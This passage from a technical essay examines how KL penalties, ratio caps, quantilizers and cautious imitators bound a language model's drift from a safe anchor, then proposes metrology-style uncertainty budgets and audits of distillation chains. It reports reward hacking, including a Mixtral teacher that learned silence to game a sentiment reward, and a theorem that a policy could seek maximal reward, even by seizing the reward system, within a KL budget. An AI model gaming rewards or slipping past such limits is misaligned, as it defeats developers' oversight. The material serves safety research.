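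Vyas and colleagues prove that a KL limit works almost as well as a ratio cap if the log-ratio is nearly the same for nearly all replies. In the example above, the log-ratio is about −0.01 for 98.8% of the policy's replies and 9.4 for the harmful ones, so the condition fails for exactly the replies that matter. The coverage assumption in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* is also a ratio cap, and it may have to be very loose, because in the same example a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows a ratio of nearly 12,000 for a one-in-a-million reply.

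The cap of exp(R/β) also requires the reward to have a maximum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that without one, if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed (their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size), some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. Suppose that for every number n the reference gives some worthless reply with probability e⁻ⁿ, and the grader mistakenly scores it n². Raising the probability of the reply for n = 100 to one in a thousand adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence and 10 to the average reward. Raising the reply for n = 10,000 to one in a million adds only 0.01 nats and increases the average reward by 100. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so their result is a warning about future rewards.

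### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a decision rule with a built-in ratio cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) explains the idea, which comes from Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of an anchor distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as under the anchor, and the rest get probability zero, so M = 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the anchor's, for any non-negative cost. Among strategies with this guarantee, quantilizers achieve the highest expected utility.

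A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 10% of the anchor's replies, has a KL divergence from the anchor of log 10, or 2.3 nats. It can raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, whereas an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to 20%. In the worst case, KL-penalised training with a reward range of R = 1 and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 is no safer than a quantilizer that picks from the top 0.0045% of the anchor's replies. Sampling n replies and keeping the one with the highest score can multiply the probability of a harmful reply by at most n, because a harmful reply has to appear among the samples to be chosen.

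*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, moving a hopping robot forwards and playing video pinball. In each task, the reward only partly matched the real goal. The quantilizers did better than agents that maximised this reward in all three tasks. But imitating all the human demonstrations, without ranking them, worked slightly better than quantilizing in the car and pinball tasks. In the robot task, a 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation.

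Carey also proves that quantilizers lose their guarantee when the missing part of the reward can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. An anchor can then look acceptable on average because its large benefits offset its large harms. A quantilizer may lose those benefits and make the harms up to 1/q times as likely.

### Long replies

Ratio caps multiply over repeated choices, which is one reason MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness of quantilizers. Picking twice from the top tenth of actions can make some pairs of actions a hundred times as likely. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) derives the general rule for controllers such as those of robots. If a new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as a safe policy does, then a safety violation over T steps is at most α^T times as likely.

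For a language model, each token is a step, so with α at 1.01, the cap for a reply of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. With α at 1.1, it is 190 million after 200 tokens. Cloete and colleagues consider the bound best suited to short episodes.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead limits the KL divergence of the whole reply from a safe model as the reply is generated. With a limit of 10 nats and a maximum of 1,000 tokens, each token is allowed 0.01 nats, and any unused allowance carries over to later tokens. If the two models agree on the first 100 tokens, the next token can use about 1 nat. The method guarantees that the total stays within 10 nats, but that is still enough to raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to 76%.

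### When the anchor is an imitation

Ideally, developers would anchor a policy to people they trust. But nobody can calculate the probability that a person would write a particular reply, so developers train a model to imitate those people and anchor the policy to this imitator. This leaves two gaps, one between the people and the imitator and one between the imitator and the policy.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small KL divergence between the trusted model and its imitator, and between the imitator and the policy, doesn't guarantee a small one between the policy and the trusted model. This is because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Their example amounts to three coins. The trusted coin never lands heads, while the imitator's and the policy's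 coins each land heads with a small probability ε/2. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero and KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is less than ε, but KL(policy ‖ trusted) is infinite because the policy's coin can land heads and the trusted coin can't.

Imitation training minimises KL(trusted ‖ imitator), which hardly penalises an imitator for occasionally doing something that the trusted people never do. Suppose the people cause some harm once in a billion replies and the imitator does so once in a million. This difference adds about a millionth of a nat to KL(trusted ‖ imitator), far too little to notice in a training loss. A policy within 0.1 nats of the imitator could cause the harm in 1.2% of its replies, about 12 million times as often as the people do.

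### The theorem on novel situations

Better imitation would not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. It gives an explanation that takes n bits to write as a program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more. The proof runs roughly as follows:

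1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people's actions. Write a longer program that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The extra code has to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for a plan. If it takes L bits, the longer program's prior weight is at least 2⁻ᴸ times the original's.
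3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least 2⁻ᴸ of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that switches to this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most L bits, or 0.69 L nats, however long it continues.

If L were 100 bits, the total divergence would be at most 69 nats. Over a million tokens, this averages 0.00007 nats per token, which looks harmless. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total KL divergence instead of the amount per token.

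More training data helps very little. It increases L because it leaves fewer events that are both simple and new, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, and no real model considers every program. The reward and the new event must both have short descriptions. L also includes the description of a number that combines the target reward with the predicted probability of the whole history, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the length of that description is hard to judge. They also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward system. The theorem proves only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the KL limit. Training might not find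 it, and a much stricter limit might still be safe.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was then close to the state of the art. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. The design of the policy network kept the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation within a budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

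With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too. The classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum score. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. Once the conversation contained some silence, Mixtral predicted more of it, much as a teacher model in distillation predicts more repetition once a loop has begun. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time.

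GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of transcript pairs, and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. The change was no smaller in longer conversations with the same total budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, a policy that always answered with silence would be more than 10 nats from real conversations, since the natural log of 22,000 is about 10, even if it were within 10 nats of Mixtral. The estimate is plausible but rough, because nobody counted silent teachers in the training data and the 10-nat policy was not always silent.

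The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's premise that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence was simple for other reasons. The sample was small, with three runs at each budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had earned much less reward than the others. In the conference version of the paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe existing systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Models have become far more capable since Mixtral, but there appears to be no published replication with a recent one.

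### Measures that add up along a chain

Some other measures do obey a triangle inequality, so developers could add their values for each link to get a limit for the whole chain. The largest log-ratio is the highest value of log(P(y)/Q(y)) for any reply y, and it's the logarithm of the smallest cap M that holds. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The Hellinger distance H comes from the overlap between the distributions:

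H² = 1 − Σ √(P(y) · Q(y))

The table shows what each guarantees about a harm that has probability p among the trusted people, given the total for the chain.

| Measure | Highest possible rate of the harm | Result for p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Largest log-ratio D | p · e^D | 0.1% if D = 6.9 |
| Total variation V | p + V | 1% if V = 0.01 |
| Hellinger distance H | about (√p + √2 · H)², for small H | 2% if H = 0.1 |

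The largest log-ratio gives the most useful guarantee for rare harms. If M, the corresponding probability ratio, is 10 for one link and 100 for the other, it is at most 1,000 for the chain. But a single reply that never appears in any sample can determine M, so sampling can't establish an upper limit on it. Per-token caps avoid this problem, but they multiply across tokens, so the limit on a whole reply is looser for longer replies.

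Total variation between two models is easy to estimate, but it counts a rise in the probability of harm from zero to 1% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. It is also a poor limit to train with. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the anchor is perfect. If that reward is flawed, the policy can start doing things the anchor never does, which a KL limit would prevent.

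The Hellinger distance can connect the two KL divergences that developers control. By a standard inequality, H² is at most half the KL divergence in either direction. Suppose KL(trusted ‖ imitator) and KL(policy ‖ imitator) are both 0.1 nats. Each Hellinger distance is then at most 0.224, and the distance from the trusted people to the policy is at most their sum, 0.447. This limits the whole chain, but very weakly, because a harm that the trusted people cause once in a million replies could still occur in up to about 36% of the policy's replies.

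Even this guarantee usually disappears for replies of normal length. An imitator that diverges from people by 0.05 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over 200 tokens. The inequality then limits H to 2.2, but H can never exceed 1 anyway. No one can measure the divergence from people precisely either, because an imitator's prediction loss is the sum of that divergence and the natural variety of human writing, and separating the two would require knowing the people's own probabilities.

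### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the anchor. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator hands the choice to the people.

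Suppose one plausible model predicts that the people would choose action A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and another predicts 50% for each. The imitator then chooses A 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If any plausible model predicts that the people would never invent a source, the imitator never invents one.

As long as the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a policy within 0.1 nats of the imitator is also within 0.1 nats of the people. The ratio cap M is 1 for the link between the people and the imitator, so the bounds for a single link apply to the whole chain.

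A constant α controls how improbable a model can be and still remain in the set. If the correct model has prior weight w, it stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this probability at least 99%. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it requested help about 487 times on average. A client needed a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the imitator requested help with roughly 4% of recommendations. No client left the agency in any of 20 runs.

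The theory guarantees much less. It shows that the cubed probabilities of asking, summed over all steps, have a finite expected total. The probability must therefore tend to fall, but the requests need not stop. For example, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in a million steps. The proven limit on the sum is also very large, about 10⁵⁰ for the travel agency if all the models start with equal weight.

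The guarantee fails if the set of candidate models doesn't include the correct one, and no computer model of a person is exactly right. Setting α also requires an estimate of w. The method takes too much computation to use with a language model, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading model trained this way. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on such a group where catastrophe is possible, because it could miss an important possibility. If the group's members shared an error, as language models often do, the lowest probability among them would contain that error too. A policy anchored to people in this way might also be unable to use good strategies that no person would think of.

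Earlier work on asking for help mostly proved that an agent would be safe, not that it would also perform well when some mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) addresses this gap with an agent that asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking both approach zero, even if it never meets the same situation twice.

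However, progress can be extremely slow. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the guaranteed average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With ten numbers, halving it takes about four million times as many steps, and describing a conversation would take far more than ten. Plaut and colleagues also measure performance against the mentor, who may be imperfect, so an agent that matched the mentor exactly could make all the mentor's mistakes.

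## An uncertainty budget for an anchored model

Limits on divergence give the worst case for a policy that stays near its anchor. Developers also need a realistic estimate of how often a finished model will misbehave and how wrong that estimate could be, and an uncertainty budget can provide both. Its arithmetic is standard metrology, and its sensitivity coefficients come from the theory of KL-penalised training, but combining the two for a language model is a proposal. The figures in the worked example are hypothetical.

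In the example, a developer is building an assistant for Swahili speakers. The developer distils an English-language anchor into a smaller student, extends the student's behaviour to Swahili, and then trains the student further with a reward and a KL penalty, using the Swahili-speaking student as the reference model. Few reviewers can check Swahili replies, so the developer predicts the rate of unsafe replies from what it knows about each step.

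### Choosing the quantity

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises evaluations that borrow labels such as "helpfulness" from model training as if their meaning were obvious. The meaning of "unsafe" isn't obvious either, so the developer specifies 500 Swahili prompts, the sampling settings, a written rule for unsafe replies and a panel of three Swahili speakers who apply the rule by majority vote. The quantity to be measured is the share of replies that the panel would call unsafe, converted to log-odds. In practice an automatic judge labels most of the replies, but the panel's verdict defines the correct label.

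A rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.60. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the odds by about a tenth, and adding 1 multiplies them by 2.7. Log-odds are convenient here because the effects of successive training steps add up:

Y = A + J + D + L − G/β

- A is the anchor's log-odds on the English version of the prompts.
- J is the error that remains after correcting the automatic judge. Its best estimate is zero.
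- D is the change that distillation makes.
- L is the difference between the student's log-odds in Swahili and in English.
- G is the reward gap against unsafe replies in the final stage.

The sensitivity coefficients are 1 for the first four terms and −1/β for the last. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* recommends writing down such a model before calculating any uncertainty.

The coefficient of 1 on A assumes that D does not depend on the anchor's error. If a student takes up only 70% of that error, the coefficient is 0.7, which would also be uncertain. If the anchor's log-odds were 2.3 too high and the coefficient had a standard uncertainty of 0.1, that uncertainty alone would contribute 0.23 to the uncertainty of the result.

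### Estimating each term

JCGM distinguishes Type A estimates of uncertainty, which come from statistics on repeated observations, from Type B estimates, which come from other sources, such as certificates, earlier data or expert judgement. Both are standard deviations and count equally in the total. A Type B estimate can be as reliable as a Type A estimate, because even a standard deviation calculated from ten observations is uncertain by 24%.

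The anchor's term is Type B. The anchor's supplier reports that 1% of the model's English replies were unsafe, with a 95% interval from 0.68% to 1.47%. In log-odds, the interval extends 0.39 on either side of the estimate. Dividing 0.39 by 1.96, the factor for a 95% interval under a normal distribution, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.20.

That interval covers only the chance involved in sampling replies, so the judge needs its own term. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's results using replies that people have also labelled. These give the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe replies it passes. If the judge flags a share p of all replies, the corrected rate is

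(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 1.4% of replies, the true rate of unsafe replies is 1.0%. Unsafe replies are so rare that about a third of these flags are false alarms. If the specificity were really 99.2%, the same flag rate would imply a true rate of only 0.67%. Measuring the specificity well enough to give the true rate a standard uncertainty of 0.15 percentage points would take about 2,700 safe replies with human labels.

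Even then, the correction may not carry over to other replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one correction suits several models. It also notes that a mismatch between the labelled replies and those the judge scores later can cause a bias that the paper's diagnostics would miss. In the example, the developer would want labels for Swahili replies as well as English ones.

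For distillation, the developer trains five trial students, each on a separate sample of the anchor's replies. Their log-odds average 0.10 above the anchor's, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The developer will use a sixth student, so the Type A standard uncertainty is 0.23 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.25. Dividing 0.23 by √5 would be wrong because it gives the uncertainty of the students' mean, not of a single student.

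The developer knows least about the transfer to Swahili. Results for similar languages suggest that L lies between 0 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the best estimate is 0.5, and the standard uncertainty is half the width of the range divided by √3, or 0.29. The developer rounds this up to 0.30. Finally, the developer retrains the reward model on different samples of preference data and finds a gap of 0.50, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05.

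### Combining the terms

Each contribution in the table is a standard uncertainty multiplied by the size of its coefficient. The shares refer to the squared total.

| Term | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Coefficient | Contribution, β = 0.5 | Share | Contribution, β = 0.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | −4.60 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.20 | 9% |
| Judge | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.15 | 5% |
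| Distillation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 13% |
| Language transfer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.30 | 19% |
| Reward gap | 0.50 | 0.05 | −1/β | 0.10 | 4% | 0.50 | 54% |
| Combined | | | | 0.47 | | 0.68 | |

With β at 0.5, the predicted log-odds of an unsafe reply are −5.00, a rate of 0.67%. Doubling the standard uncertainty gives an interval with about 95% coverage, which is a factor of 2.6 either way in the odds, or rates from 0.26% to 1.7%. With β at 0.1, the predicted rate is about 1 in 8,100 and the factor is 3.9, so the interval runs from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,100. The lower β gives a much safer model if the reward gap is right, but the uncertainty is larger relative to the predicted rate.

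The anchor's contribution is 0.20 in both cases. Raising β further would reduce only the reward term, so the total could not fall below 0.46. At β = 0.1, halving the uncertainty of the reward gap would cut the total from 0.68 to 0.53, while perfect knowledge of the anchor would cut it only to 0.65. At β = 0.5, the developer should collect more Swahili data, since halving the language term would cut the total from 0.47 to 0.40.

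Doubling gives 95% coverage only if the result is roughly normal and the uncertainties are well known. If the reward term rested on just three reward models, its uncertainty of 0.05 would be a very rough estimate. JCGM's correction for small samples would raise the multiplier at β = 0.1 from 2 to about 2.45, and the factor in the odds from 3.9 to 5.3.

### Correcting a known bias

Reviewers now reread a sample of the anchor's English replies and find that the supplier's figure was too low by 0.40 in log-odds. The anchor's real rate is about 1.5%, not 1%. With β at 0.5, the developer could respond in three ways:

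| Treatment | Predicted rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the estimate | 1.0% | 0.39% to 2.5% |
| Leave the bias in | 0.67% | 0.26% to 1.7% |
| Leave the bias in and widen the interval by 0.40 each way | 0.67% | 0.17% to 2.5% |

If the developer ignored the bias, the interval would contain the true value only about 87% of the time. Widening the interval restores the coverage, but JCGM advises against it except in special circumstances. The wider interval has the same upper end as the corrected one but also includes low rates that the new evidence has made implausible. Anyone using the result in a further calculation would also need the best estimate and a realistic uncertainty, not a deliberately cautious one.

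Correcting the prediction does not make the model's replies any safer. To remove the extra 0.40 from the model's behaviour, the developer would have to increase the reward gap by 0.40β, or 0.20 in this case.

### Ten languages with one anchor

If the developer extends a student to ten languages, it may want the average log-odds across them. Averaging reduces the contribution of independent transfer errors from 0.30 to 0.30/√10, or 0.095. The anchor's contribution stays at 0.20 because all ten languages share the same anchor. If they also share the same student, judge and reward model, the standard uncertainty of the average is 0.38 at β = 0.5. Dividing the single-language figure of 0.47 by √10 would give 0.15, which is far too low.

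JCGM describes the same mistake with ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory has calibrated against one standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. When the ten are connected in series, their errors add up to an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating their errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms.

In the language example, the shared terms account for 0.135 of the squared total of 0.225, so the results for any two languages have a correlation of 0.6. The developer can include this correlation in the calculation or, more simply, list each shared input once and average only the terms that differ. When the developer compares two languages, the shared terms cancel, as the mass standard's error does between two weighings. The two transfer errors then give the difference a standard uncertainty of 0.42.

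Errors in different rows of the table can also be correlated. If the same raters supplied data for both the anchor and the reward model, their blind spots could make both errors shift the result in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between the two contributions would add 2 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.50 to the squared total at β = 0.1, raising the combined uncertainty from 0.68 to 0.75.

### When the linear rule fails

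The law of propagation gives the right standard uncertainty for any linear model, as JCGM notes in its supplement on Monte Carlo methods. But the reward term is linear only if all unsafe replies face the same reward gap. Graders may recognise most unsafe replies and miss the rest. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 to safe replies and to the unsafe ones it misses, and 0 to those it recognises. If it misses a share h of the reference model's unsafe replies, the final stage changes the log-odds by

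log(h + (1 − h) · e^(−1/β))

At β = 0.1, training almost eliminates the unsafe replies that the grader recognises, so the change is close to log h. If the developer knows only that h lies between 0 and 4%, the linear rule gives an estimate of −3.91 with a standard uncertainty of 0.58. Doubling that uncertainty puts the upper end of the interval at −2.76, which would mean that the grader misses 6.3% of unsafe replies, more than the 4% limit allows.

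The Monte Carlo method avoids the linear approximation:

1. Draw a random value for every input from its own distribution. Here that means a value of h between 0 and 4% and normally distributed values for the other terms.
2. Put these values into the full formula and record the result.
3. Repeat this many times, perhaps a million, and sort the results.
4. Take their mean as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

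For the reward step alone, this gives a standard deviation of 0.97 and an interval from −6.9 to −3.2. The other four terms bring the combined standard uncertainty to 1.08, compared with 0.74 under the linear rule. The distribution has a long tail towards very low rates, so the shortest interval containing 95% of the results differs from the middle 95%. JCGM asks users to state which of the two they report.

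Monte Carlo propagation can also check the simpler calculation, since close agreement between the two methods supports the simpler result. However, it cannot correct a wrong assumption about the inputs. If the grader actually missed 10% of unsafe replies, drawing a million miss rates between 0 and 4% would not reveal the error.

### Disagreement about what counts as unsafe

People disagree about how a model should behave, so the quantity may not have a single true value. Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. JCGM's example is the thickness of a sheet of material. If the definition doesn't say where on the sheet to measure, different places give different answers that are all correct. Reducing this spread requires a more complete definition rather than more careful measurement.

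Chip manufacturers have a similar difficulty defining the width of a line on a chip. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026) points out that "width" could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average, and that different instruments measure different versions under the same name. Before national laboratories compare results, they try to agree on one definition and account for how each method departs from it.

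The developer could estimate definitional uncertainty by having several panels judge the same replies using the same written rule. If three panels put the unsafe rate at 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.2%, the log-odds of those rates have a standard deviation of 0.44. Adding this as a sixth term would raise the total at β = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.65 and make disagreement between panels the largest term in the budget.

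*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) separates one rater's indecision about a rule from disagreement between raters. The distinction matters because indecision often comes from missing context, which the developer can supply. Clearer wording may also settle some disagreements, but people with different values may read a rule the same way and still object to it.

The developer can remove the definitional term by naming one panel as the authority, as at the start of the example. The result then describes only that panel's standard. If the panels represent communities with different norms, a separate result for each would be more useful than one result with a wide interval, because the average might not match what any community wants.

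### Measuring without a natural unit

A more basic objection is that good behaviour has no unit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract concepts indirectly and have no definite metric. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that physical metrology suits hardware signals, while measuring behaviour such as scheming may be more like psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

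Physical measurements often have a fixed point in nature. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a thermocouple with a small metal ingot inside it. The ingot melts at a known temperature, so the instrument can detect and correct its own drift. Safe replies have no such fixed point, so people would have to agree on one.

Metrologists already work with agreed references of this kind. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of the hardness of metals, the octane number of petrol and pain on a scale from zero to five, each defined by a conventional procedure. The paper also describes a 2024 international standard for reference materials with qualitative properties, under which producers should document the reference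 they used to assign a property. A public set of replies with agreed labels could serve as a reference material for judges.

On a pain scale, the step from one to two may not equal the step from four to five, so adding and subtracting scores makes little sense. The share of unsafe replies is based on a count, so its values can be added and subtracted in the budget. A model with a 2% rate gives twice as many unsafe replies as one with a 1% rate, but it may not do twice the harm, since one reply can be far worse than another.

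Agreeing on a rule would let laboratories compare their results, but it would not show that the rule captures safety. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates a broad concept, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures that version and the resulting measurements. An uncertainty budget covers the last two. Psychometric methods are better suited to testing whether the written rule is a valid version of "safe". If the rule omits some harm, every laboratory that adopts it will make the same error.

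### Metrology for classifiers

An automatic judge is a classifier, and metrologists have begun to study uncertainty in classification. They have not yet agreed on how to express it, or on whether classification counts as measurement. Their official vocabulary restricts "measurement" to quantities and uses "examination" for properties such as blood group or species.

Bilson and colleagues, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's output: errors in the training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, the fitted parameters and errors in new inputs. They propose passing the full set of class probabilities to the next calculation instead of only the most likely class. A single summary number can hide important differences between predictions. In one of their examples, two predictions over six classes both give the leading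 class 50%. The first spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the other five classes, while the second gives 46% to just one of them. A measure based only on the leading class gives both predictions an uncertainty of 0.60, whereas normalised entropy, which uses all the probabilities, gives 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

For the assistant, this would mean adding up the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. Suppose that, out of 2,000 replies, the judge assigns an 80% probability of being unsafe to 20 replies, 10% to another 80 and 0.1% to the remaining 1,900. Counting verdicts gives 20 unsafe replies. Adding the probabilities gives about 26, with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 if the replies are independent.

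The sum is only as accurate as the probabilities that go into it. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of land cover in satellite images from 2020. It misclassified 1.2% of other pixels from that year, but 5.7% of pixels from 2021. Its probabilities worsened even more, from 0.08 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common each class is. A judge tested on one model's English replies could deteriorate in the same way on another model's Swahili replies.

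These methods would improve the judge's row in the budget but do little for the other rows. Bilson et al. and Adel et al. both treat a trained model as part of the measuring process, whereas an anchor serves as the standard.

### Failures with no row in the table

The budget includes only errors that somebody has thought of. *Titanic overconfidence* uses the term "dark uncertainty" for uncertainty that escapes evaluation.

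An independent measurement can reveal that the budget is missing something. In the example, the developer predicts log-odds of −5.00 with a standard uncertainty of 0.47. If a panel then reads enough Swahili replies to measure −3.60 with a standard uncertainty of 0.25, the two results differ by 1.40. The standard uncertainty of the difference is about 0.54, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Either the budget is missing a term or one of the estimates is badly wrong. JCGM advises revising the model when an independent result contradicts it.

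A developer with a record of such comparisons could also estimate the typical size of the errors its budgets leave out. If the differences between earlier predictions and the panels' results had a standard deviation of 0.9, but the budgets implied 0.54, the unexplained part would be √(0.9² − 0.54²), or 0.72. Adding this term to the budget would raise the total at β = 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.86 and widen the factor in the odds from 2.6 to 5.6. This is a reasonable allowance for oversights like those of the past, but it does not cover a new type of failure that neither the prompts nor the panel's rule would reveal.

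## Auditing the chain from the anchor to the deployed model

An uncertainty budget relies on facts about each training step, such as which model served as the anchor and how often it misbehaved. An auditor has to check those facts, recover any that are missing, test the finished model against something outside the chain, and decide whether the result is good enough. Measurement laboratories do this routinely. The full audit is still a proposal for language models, although researchers have published methods for some parts of it.

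### What the record should contain

*Provenance in the Context of Metrological Traceability* (2025) explains that traceability requires documents because people at the end of a chain usually cannot see the work done upstream. For example, a factory that buys a calibrated gauge relies on a certificate and on outside assessors who regularly inspect the laboratory that issued it.

The paper proposes keeping such records in PROV, a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium. PROV describes entities (such as a mass standard or a data file), activities (such as a calibration, with its start and end times) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In one example, Canada's National Research Council measured a 7 mm block of tungsten carbide. Its length differed from the nominal value by 2 nanometres, with an expanded uncertainty of 31 nanometres. The record identifies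 the measuring method, three lasers with their own dated calibration reports, and conditions that can affect the measurement, such as air pressure and the block's temperature. If one laser later proves faulty, the laboratory can trace every result that depended on it.

The same structure suits a trained model. For the hypothetical Swahili assistant whose budget gave a predicted rate of 0.67%, the record might look like this:

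| Link | What to identify | Settings to keep | Log-odds of an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Supplier, exact version, dates of use | System prompt, sampling settings | −4.60, uncertainty 0.20 |
| Distillation | Training prompts, anchor's replies, filters | Loss, number of passes, random seed | Up 0.10, uncertainty 0.25 |
| Extension to Swahili | Translated prompts, translation system | Anchor language, loss | Up 0.50, uncertainty 0.30 |
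| Reward training | Reference model, reward model, preference data | β, number of reference resets | Down 1.00, uncertainty 0.10 |
| Release | Exact version in use | System prompt, output filters | −5.00 predicted, uncertainty 0.47 |

The total includes a further 0.15 for the automatic judge, whose version the developer should also record.

The audit record should identify each teacher by its model name and by what was in its prompt, because the same model can teach different things depending on what it is shown. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes methods in which the teacher sees a worked solution or feedback that the student never gets. If a student has several teachers, the record should also show which teacher supervised which prompts.

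Notes to the official definition, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.41 metrological traceability*, require the record to include when a laboratory used its reference. They also advise matching the effort spent on each input to its contribution to the result. In the Swahili example, the language step contributes 40% of the squared uncertainty and the reward gap 4%, so the language step needs far more checking than the reward gap.

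### How the chain breaks

When a developer does not disclose the teacher model, an auditor is missing the start of the chain. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training on the outputs of American models without permission. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The advisory calls distillation legitimate and useful, but objects to its scale and to the breach of the American companies' terms. The missing information matters more to an auditor than the legal dispute, because an unnamed teacher is equally hard to check whether or not its use was permitted.

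The advisory also shows why dates and versions matter. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's first release. Either the dates are wrong or the entries refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. So an auditor could not use the list to tell which teacher's errors to look for in which model.

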